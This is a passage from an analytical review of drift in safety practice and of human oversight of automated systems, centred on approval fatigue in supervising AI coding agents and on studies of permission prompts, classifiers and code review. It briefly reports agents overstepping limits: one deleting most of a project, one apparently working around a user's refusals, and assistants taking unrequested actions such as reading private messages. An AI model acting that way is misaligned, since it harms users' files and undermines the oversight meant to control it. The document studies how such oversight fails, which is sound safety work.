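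Snook used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation. Each group then adapts them to its own work, usually for sensible reasons, and nothing goes wrong as long as the groups seldom depend on one another. The drift becomes dangerous when they do depend on one another, because each group knows its own shortcuts but assumes the others still follow the written rules.

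The same thing could happen at the warehouse. The evening guard stops locking the inner gate because the night guard patrols the yard. The night guard stops patrolling because he believes the gate is locked. Either shortcut might be safe alone, but together they leave the yard open. Neither guard has seen a warning and decided to accept it, so a review of alarms would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to compare what both guards actually do.

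Practical drift explains how several groups at Minot could fail at once, but it does not necessarily excuse each person. The officer's task was simple, and checking the other wing would have taken little time. His omission was plain negligence if earlier crews had usually checked both wings, but he was following a local custom if they had usually checked only one. To decide which it was, the records of earlier flights would matter more than his explanation.

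### The Teixeira leaks

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His security clearance gave him access to far more than his job required. He posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord, and federal agents arrested him in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general published its findings that December.

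Members of his unit knew of as many as four questionable incidents. In September 2022, someone saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket. His supervisors told him to stop taking notes, but nobody established what he had written or whether he had destroyed it. In October they ordered him to stop searching through intelligence after he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work. Supervisors recorded incidents in memos, but he kept his access.

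The Teixeira case looks like Vaughan's cycle, in which people acknowledge a warning, deal with it in a limited way and carry on when no harm appears. Here they could not see the harm because Teixeira was causing it online. This was not habituation in the ordinary sense, because there were only four incidents, and people noticed each one and either confronted him or wrote it down.

But the inspector general found a motive that Vaughan's theory does not require. A few members of the unit who knew more than the others deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. They knew they should report his behaviour and had not come to see it as acceptable. The inspector general thought the leaks would probably have ended months earlier if any of them had come forward.

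Fear can make a supervisor set the threshold for reporting too high even if his judgement is sound. If he reports a harmless airman, the airman may lose his clearance and investigators may come into the unit, whereas most of the damage from staying silent about a dangerous one would probably fall on others. Like a guard who has to walk in the rain to protect the owner's stock, he may therefore demand more evidence than his employer would want. Training him to recognise warning signs would not help much, because he already recognises them.

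Normalisation better explains another part of the case, in which leaders openly widened what was normal, apparently with good intentions. The unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The inspector general criticised this because it blurred the rule that people should see only what they need for their jobs. If network technicians regularly hear intelligence they do not need, one who asks for more may seem keen rather than suspicious.

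The failure to check the note looks like simple negligence, because the supervisors had already decided that it was a problem and checking would have taken minutes.

### Hindsight and a stretched concept

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette as a product of hindsight. Someone playing roulette knows the next shot may kill him, but NASA's managers did not think they were taking such a risk. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing each decision in order, using only what people knew at the time.

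Her method does not remove hindsight entirely, because she still chose the O-rings knowing that they had destroyed a shuttle. Engineers had also accepted many other anomalies that never caused a disaster, and a researcher could probably trace a similar series of approvals for those. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered serious, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its reviews did not approve everything. As with the breach inquiries, there is no comparison with cases in which nothing went wrong. A researcher would have to list all the accepted anomalies and find out whether those for which the standard was gradually loosened caused more harm than the rest.

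The Columbia accident partly counters this objection. Six years earlier, Vaughan had warned that NASA's reforms had left many organisational causes of the Challenger disaster in place. But the Columbia board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation, since she worked on its staff and the board compared its evidence with her published findings. An experimental spacecraft was also fairly likely to have another accident anyway.

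Another objection is that people now apply the phrase to almost any broken rule. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) traces how her theory spread by analogy into public debate and policy. In *System Effects*, she herself extends it to drug use in sport, the abuse of prisoners in Iraq and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Parts of these cases may fit, since small steps can make a practice seem ordinary to the people involved. But an athlete who hides a syringe knows that others would object, whereas the booster engineers presented charts of the erosion to their superiors.

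"Normalisation of deviance" is a good description of a guard's missed walks to the fence only if people in authority know about them and have come to regard them as normal. Vaughan lists several other reasons why people break rules. A rule may be too complicated, too new or too vague, or it may seem irrelevant or get in the way of the work. A guard who has never heard of the rule about walking to the fence needs to be told about it. One who writes false patrol times in the log is hiding a breach she knows her employer has not accepted. If the phrase also covers cases like these, it no longer helps anyone choose a remedy.

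The hardest objection to answer is that the same process can be ordinary learning. Organisations have to revise standards that prove too strict, and warehouse guards who kept investigating every moving bush would waste their time. A safe year may be a good reason to relax a rule, or it may just be luck, and the organisation may not be able to tell which at the time.

Even without hindsight, however, the engineers had a reason to stop in the O-ring record. They had predicted the maximum possible erosion, which gave them a fair test of whether they understood the joint. When a ring lost almost twice that amount, they decided that the prediction had not applied to it and kept relying on the same kind of analysis for the other joints.

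## Experiments with people who check automated systems and AI agents

Unlike the booster engineers, who had years of visible damage to debate, a person checking an automated system may see no warning signs. The system can be right for so long that its first serious mistake looks like the correct output that came before it. People check less after such a long run of correct results, which is called automation complacency. The first experiments to measure its effects used a simulated cockpit.

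### Watching an automatic monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the computer missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), appears to describe the first experiment in detail.

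In that experiment, 24 adults worked through four half-hour sessions, with 16 faults in every ten minutes. When the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes.

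People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that it missed, whereas detection stayed low among people with the constant one. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the experimenters switched the computer's monitoring off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

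The rarity of faults cannot explain the gap between the groups, because both had an average of 4.5 to catch per block. The alternating computer left people two faults in one block and seven in the next, while the constant computer left some people two in every block and others seven. Within the constant group, people with seven faults to catch did no better than people with two, although a real difference could easily go unnoticed with so few participants. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that the computer's steady performance had led people to form an opinion of it early and stop testing it. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had written about mindsets that form at a first encounter and become more fixed with repetition.

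The effect also depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. In the main experiment, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the computer would miss some faults. "Complacency" may be a harsh word for people who were partly following instructions. Still, a computer that missed seven faults in 16 needed checking. At the warehouse, software that sorts the camera pictures would be most dangerous when the guard is also signing in drivers.

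### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Many ask for permission before each command, which makes the user the last check on a system that is usually right. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports a large test of this arrangement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

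A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that decides whether a command may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

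Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. They blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it let through, where a second check was most needed. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both the testers and the classifier.

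The table gives hits and misses but not false alarms, because Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the study. Without that figure, it is impossible to calculate d′. Suppose the testers refused 3 per cent of harmless prompts, the rate at which users refuse permission requests in real work. Their d′ would then be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning that they were weak at telling harmful commands from harmless ones and needed a great deal of evidence before refusing.

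### How much the repetition explains

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level.

The decline, which looks like approval fatigue, accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 per cent. Even among testers who had already seen 50 prompts, about 83 of every 95 misses would still have happened at the early rate.

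Repetition may have done more harm than this calculation suggests, because the early rate may already reflect some habituation. Habituation usually weakens a response most in the first few repetitions, and some "early" testers may already have approved several prompts. Those who used coding agents in their own work could also have had months of prior repetition. A better baseline would come from people who saw the dangerous command as their first-ever permission prompt, although they might miss it because they did not understand it.

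The comparison could also exaggerate the decline. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Suppose that 17 of every 100 testers read every prompt and always catch the danger, and the other 83 never catch it. If reading slows the careful testers so much that only a quarter of them reach the fiftieth prompt, while all the others do, the late group will contain about four careful testers for every 83 careless ones. The catch rate will fall from 17 to 5 per cent even though no tester has changed.

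The vendor could have prevented this by placing the dangerous prompt at a random position and making sure that every tester reached it. Anthropic did not explain how the vendor chose when to show the prompt. It also did not say how many testers were in each group, so the blocking rate among those who met the command late may be based on few people. If 100 testers met the command late and five blocked it, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent.

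If individual testers did become less careful, habituation is only one possible reason. Each harmless prompt is also evidence that the agent is safe. By Laplace's rule, the rule of thumb applied earlier to Egypt's exercises, the estimated chance that the next prompt is dangerous falls from one in seven after five harmless prompts to one in 52 after fifty. Testers may also have grown tired or wanted to finish. Running the classifier alongside the testers doesn't separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of what they had learnt about the agent, but a rest halfway through would help, because it would relieve the tiredness without changing what they had learnt.

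### Why so many testers missed it from the start

The wording of the prompts may explain the early miss rate of about 83 per cent, which repetition within the session cannot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts display a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Anthropic called its test commands clearly dangerous, but the danger may be less clear to a tester who has a few seconds and another task in mind than to the engineer who selected the commands.

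People did much better with plainer prompts in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one group, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. Those averages give a d′ of about 1.8.

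Their answers varied greatly with the action. Only four of the 34 stopped an unrequested telephone call to the airport, but 27 stopped a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome the call. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were supposed to be unacceptable regardless of personal preference, which makes the testers' lower rate of stopping them more striking.

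Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. For another 44 people, a model had already approved eight harmless actions, so they saw only ten prompts, seven of which went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, no better than the people who saw all 18. This group should have done better if a heavy load of harmless prompts were the main problem. But 18 prompts in a study of about 11 minutes may be too few to reduce anyone's attention, and even the larger set included many actions worth refusing, so the experiment cannot show what happens after hundreds of routine approvals.

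Indifference is another possible explanation. A tester loses nothing by wiping a disposable test environment, while a programmer who wipes her own files may lose a week's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time available and their fatigue. Anthropic's testers may have correctly judged that there was no risk. But Yan's participants also had nothing real at stake and still blocked more than half of the excessive actions, so low stakes alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 13.6 per cent.

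TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions after receiving deliberately wrong AI suggestions. They could always reply that they did not know. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence almost doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. However, small payments motivate people less than the fear of destroying a customer's database, so people guarding their own systems may still do better than Anthropic's result suggests.

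The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which has the opposite effect because people usually take more care when they expect someone to check their work. A programmer working alone has no such reminder. Nobody can tell which influence was stronger without repeating the test on people's real projects.

### Whose study it was

Anthropic had an interest in the tester study's outcome. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had already presented the classifier as an answer to approval fatigue. The August article that reported the study also announced that the classifier would replace manual approval as the usual setting. No peer-reviewed version of the study seems to have appeared.

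This interest gave the company influence over a comparison that depends heavily on which commands were included, though it does not make the counts false. The classifier is designed to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would have an advantage over people in a test made up of obvious examples, but might not in one that depended on knowing what the user wanted. The choice of commands is less able to explain the testers' poor result, because even if a fairer choice had doubled the share they caught, they would still have missed nearly three quarters of the commands.

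The programmer and blogger Simon Willison gave an independent response the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He also pointed out that the classifier would have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. His main doubt was about the announcement's separate claim that the system resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and he wanted more independent confirmation of it.

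Willison did not discuss how Anthropic ran the tester study, but his post reproduces a chart whose caption calls the participants "paid developers". Anthropic's article calls them "paid testers" and "paid professional testers". The difference matters because a working programmer should recognise a destructive command more easily than someone who tests websites for a living. No detailed critique of the study's design seems to have been published.

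### Wrong answers after a run of right ones

To test whether a system's good record makes people careless, an experimenter must first establish that record. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did this with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

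When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions clearly influenced them, but the experiment does not show that starting with ten correct suggestions caused this influence. Showing that would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included some errors.

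People who follow automated advice most of the time can still notice some of its mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which an automated adviser recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants followed 75.3 per cent of its correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Counting refusals of wrong advice as hits and refusals of correct advice as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.5, so participants had some ability to spot mistakes, but not enough to reject most of them.

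People can also agree with an agent at a high rate when there is no mistake to find. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 50 analysts used an agent to evaluate a fictional farm programme. For each of four decisions about method, the agent argued for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. This is strong evidence that the agent influenced them, but the 86 per cent is not an error rate because both options were reasonable. The report also contains no evidence that agreement grew with repetition.

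### An experiment in which people improved

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in performance over a session. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed ten of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent).

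The participants did better in the second round than in the first, which repetition alone would not explain. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed, so many learnt that they had approved a faulty one. They had also practised. And because only one in three of the agent's programs was correct at first, they never had a long run of success to get used to. The result suggests that people can recover when they learn about their misses, but it doesn't show that they stay alert without that feedback.

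More surprisingly, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. This resembles dishabituation whose benefit fades very quickly. The equivalent at the warehouse would be a guard who, after a false picture from the sorting software, checks the next picture carefully but not the one after that.

The finding is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others: participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in one and 8 per cent in another. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. However, participants caught about 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round. If the failure only sharpened attention for a while, the catch rate should have fallen back towards 39 per cent, not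 to 9 per cent. The counts also add up to 13 of 35, or 37 per cent, but the paper elsewhere gives 40 per cent for the same comparison. The discrepancy is a single task, but one more catch would double the 9 per cent figure.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants had been confident or very confident about 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed and rated. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Successful participants also spent more of their time not using the keyboard (62 per cent compared with 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading. An employer who judged reviewers by their confidence or visible activity could therefore pick the wrong ones.

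Skill with the material helped in this experiment, as it had with the mammograms. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, though these groups are small. Frequent users of AI agents did not check them detectably better or worse than other participants, which is slight evidence against the idea that heavy everyday use makes reviewers less careful.

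### Rarity across the experiments

The share of errors that people caught was higher in the experiments where errors were more common.

| Experiment | Wrong or excessive items | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 of 6, plus 2 visible failures | 39% |
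| Yan, everyday actions, all needing approval | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The low-prevalence effect would predict this, but four experiments with different people, tasks and kinds of error cannot establish it. A silent programming defect is also harder to see than an unwanted purchase. In the cockpit experiment, where the task stayed the same, people with more faults to catch did not catch a larger share.

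A direct test would give similar people similar prompts and vary only how many correct outputs come before the wrong one. Anthropic's study comes closest, but it is unclear whether it assigned those numbers at random. The experiments are also short compared with a reviewer's job. A reviewer who approves 100 actions a day would reach the fiftieth prompt, where Anthropic's longest comparison begins, halfway through the first day.

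## Records of people reviewing AI output at work

Workplace records can cover the same reviewer for months, which none of the experiments in the previous section did. But because nobody planted the errors, the records usually show what a reviewer approved but not whether she should have approved it.

### Seven months of code review

AI agents submit code to shared projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can review before they join the main program. In the preprint *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied these reviews on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. The study covers 207 days in 2025 and focuses on 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents and together wrote 11,429 reviews.

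A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request further changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and found that approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of the early reviews to 36.8 per cent of the late ones. About 52 per cent of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change. These individual changes are noisy because half the reviewers wrote no more than about 17 reviews, so one extra approval could move a person's early or late rate by more than ten points. But chance is unlikely to explain the average change across 400 people.

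The researchers also put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths, which the table combines into fifths. The last column covers reviews that were neither approvals nor requests for changes.

| Each person's reviews, in order | Approved | Changes requested | Comment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Second fifth | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| Third fifth | 34% | 7% | 59% |
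| Fourth fifth | 33% | 7% | 60% |
| Last fifth | 41% | 6% | 53% |

Requests for changes fell early and then levelled off, as expected with habituation. Approvals followed a different pattern, barely changing at first and rising most at the end.

Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code) fell 22 per cent between the first tenth of reviews and the last, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The number of words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5.

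### The comparison with human code

If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they should have approved more human code too. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' work and 37.8 per cent of the human work. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agent code. The human rate fell further in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews.

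This is evidence against a general loss of attention. But the comparison is between monthly averages, and only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually. The work may also have changed. If programmers began giving their routine tasks to agents, more of the easy changes would have come from agents, which would raise the approval rate for agent code and lower the rate for human code even if every reviewer stayed equally strict.

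Yu and colleagues reply that the agents' pull requests did not get smaller. But size is a weak measure of difficulty, because one altered line in a password check may need more care than 500 lines of test data.

### Experience or the calendar

The agents received updates during 2025, so the code they wrote may have improved for everyone. To separate this from the effect of experience, the researchers fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already written. They left out 57 people, almost none of whom had ever approved anything. Approval rose with experience for 65 per cent of the reviewers and with the date for 46 per cent, so experience seems to matter more.

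A person gains experience as the weeks pass, so a model can hardly separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date using 17 reviews. A stronger test would compare people in the same week of June, some on their fifth review and others on their fiftieth.

Even if experience is the cause, reviewers may have become better at directing the agent rather than more careless. The person reviewing an agent's code may also have given it the task, and she may learn to write clearer instructions or to choose tasks that the agent does well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. The study measured knowledge of the subject more than practice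 with the agent, and a model made the ratings. Still, it suggests that the quality of an agent's work depends partly on who directs it.

### Whether the reviewers had stopped looking

Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits their results better than justified trust alone. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

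A reviewer who approves 45 per cent of sound submissions and 10 per cent of faulty ones would see her approval rate rise from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, with no change in her standards, if the share of sound code rose from 57 to 77 per cent. That would be a large improvement in half a year, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Agents may also have needed fewer revisions, which would raise the share of reviews that are approvals. A reviewer who comments twice on successive versions of a change before approving it gives one approval in three reviews, compared with one in two if she comments only once.

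The researchers infer habituation mainly from the decline in comments. They reason that reviewers who had good reason to trust the output more would approve it more often but inspect it just as thoroughly. However, those reviewers would also have good reason to inspect it less.

Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than objections do. If approvals had no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the overall average would fall from 1.01 to 0.81 merely because approvals had become more common. Real approvals contain some comments, so this cannot explain the whole decline, but it could explain much of it. The same problem affects the study's finding that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. Counting comments only on approved changes would be more informative.

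Waiting time is no better as a measure of attention. The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer in a queue and were then read more quickly, but they did not measure reading time. A longer wait also gives automatic tests and other reviewers time to find the faults first, which would leave less to comment on.

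Some of the tests proposed for the warehouse guard would work on these records. A habituated reviewer should comment more after a two-week holiday, because habituation should partly fade during the break, while trust based on an agent's record should not. A reviewer who is weighing the stakes should keep questioning changes to login or payment code while approving spelling corrections quickly. She should also approve more of the work of agents whose code caused fewer problems later. The study is good evidence that people approved more and wrote less, but it will remain weak evidence that they missed more faults until someone runs these tests or plants faults in the code.

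### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In March, it had put the figure at 93 per cent, but it did not say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so the rise may not be real.

Careful users can still have a high approval rate. If one command in 200 were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would approve 99.5 per cent. It matters more whether users refuse the dangerous commands, which usage data cannot show. The test with 1,053 testers suggests that users often approve these commands.

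Anthropic also compares prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, 13 times the rate for prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. Users are evidently still willing to refuse the agent some things, but they would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read every prompt carefully. Plans arrive less often, come with more explanation and concern what to build, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach. In Anthropic's study of expertise, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Comparing each user's first hundred prompts with her thousandth would be a better test for habituation.

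Many users have turned off some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

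Once a user has written such a rule, no prompt appears, so habituation cannot explain what she misses. The rule is more like the warehouse owner's "known issue" label, and it can stay in place after it is no longer needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

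Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automatic classifier, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier. Manual approval did not stop every such action. But users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise its rate of harm however carefully they read.

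### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

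Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had merely stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, as we would expect if they were actively supervising.

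People may instead turn off prompts because they are tired of them, and interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic had a model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five leading reasons was to stop a dangerous action, though some corrections may have done so. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that in more than 90 per cent of steps, even experienced users do not intervene.

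The averages don't show whether the same people do both things. One group might approve everything and watch nothing while another interrupts constantly. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The analysis included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Manual approval is also the default for new users, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they wanted.

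Supervising an agent by interrupting it works only if the person is watching and the action can be undone. Half of all turns are easy to watch because they last about 45 seconds or less, but the longest one in a thousand runs for more than 45 minutes. Someone supervising a turn that long has the same problems as Mackworth's observers, who also had to watch for rare events over long periods. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, but for those a prompt beforehand may be the last chance to prevent harm.

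Each reading is therefore likely to be right about some users. To find out how common each is, Anthropic could look at sessions in which an agent working without prompts began something destructive, and count how often the user stopped it in time. If experienced users stopped the agent more often than beginners who saw a prompt for the same kind of action, the change of method would be an improvement.

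### What reviewers say

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all alike and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

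These accounts are consistent with habituation, but also with impatience and growing trust. People may also overestimate how careful they are. About 70 per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 people who reported paying close attention did not report reading carefully. Some may have thought checking the file name was enough, and 31.8 per cent of respondents said they checked it.

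Other answers suggest that people weigh the stakes. About 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. If people behave as they say, much of their inattention is selective and may be reasonable. The exception is time pressure, which lowers scrutiny without making the action safer. One interviewee with three hours to deliver said he would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

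Refusing a request does not always help. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it had respected his refusals. A user in this position may reasonably decide that reading the requests is not worth the effort.

The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This matters for any tool that uses past clicks to decide when it can stop asking for approval. The researchers recruited volunteers largely through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not apply to programmers in general.

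### When damage follows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* starts from reports of harm instead. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, no warning appeared at the moment of danger because the user had earlier let the agent act without asking, perhaps after answering hundreds of harmless prompts. The other 25 involved the uninformative prompts described in the previous section.

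The 80 reports are about 28 per cent of the total, and in Anthropic's data a quarter of sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If that were typical of other products, automatic approval would be about as common in the damage reports as in ordinary use, and the reports would not be evidence that it makes damage more likely. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and go back to February 2024, and some do not involve actual harm. As with the breach inquiries, there is also no count of cases without accidents to compare them with.

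The reports are more useful on whether people can repair mistakes afterwards. In the reports that gave these details, 83 per cent of users noticed the damage immediately, but often too late to undo it, and 40 per cent of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones.

### Physicians who signed denials in batches

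In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Its algorithm flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, so quickly that their attention hardly had time to fade.

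Internal documents showed that Cigna doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 of them, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

A doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this figure is more informative than the code reviewers' waiting times, although a longer reading time would not prove that a reviewer was careful. The figure is not evidence of habituation, because nothing suggests that the doctors had once taken longer. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX cases and that manual review would be an administrative hassle. A new doctor would have faced the same batches, so a more alert reviewer would have made little difference unless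 she also opened the files.

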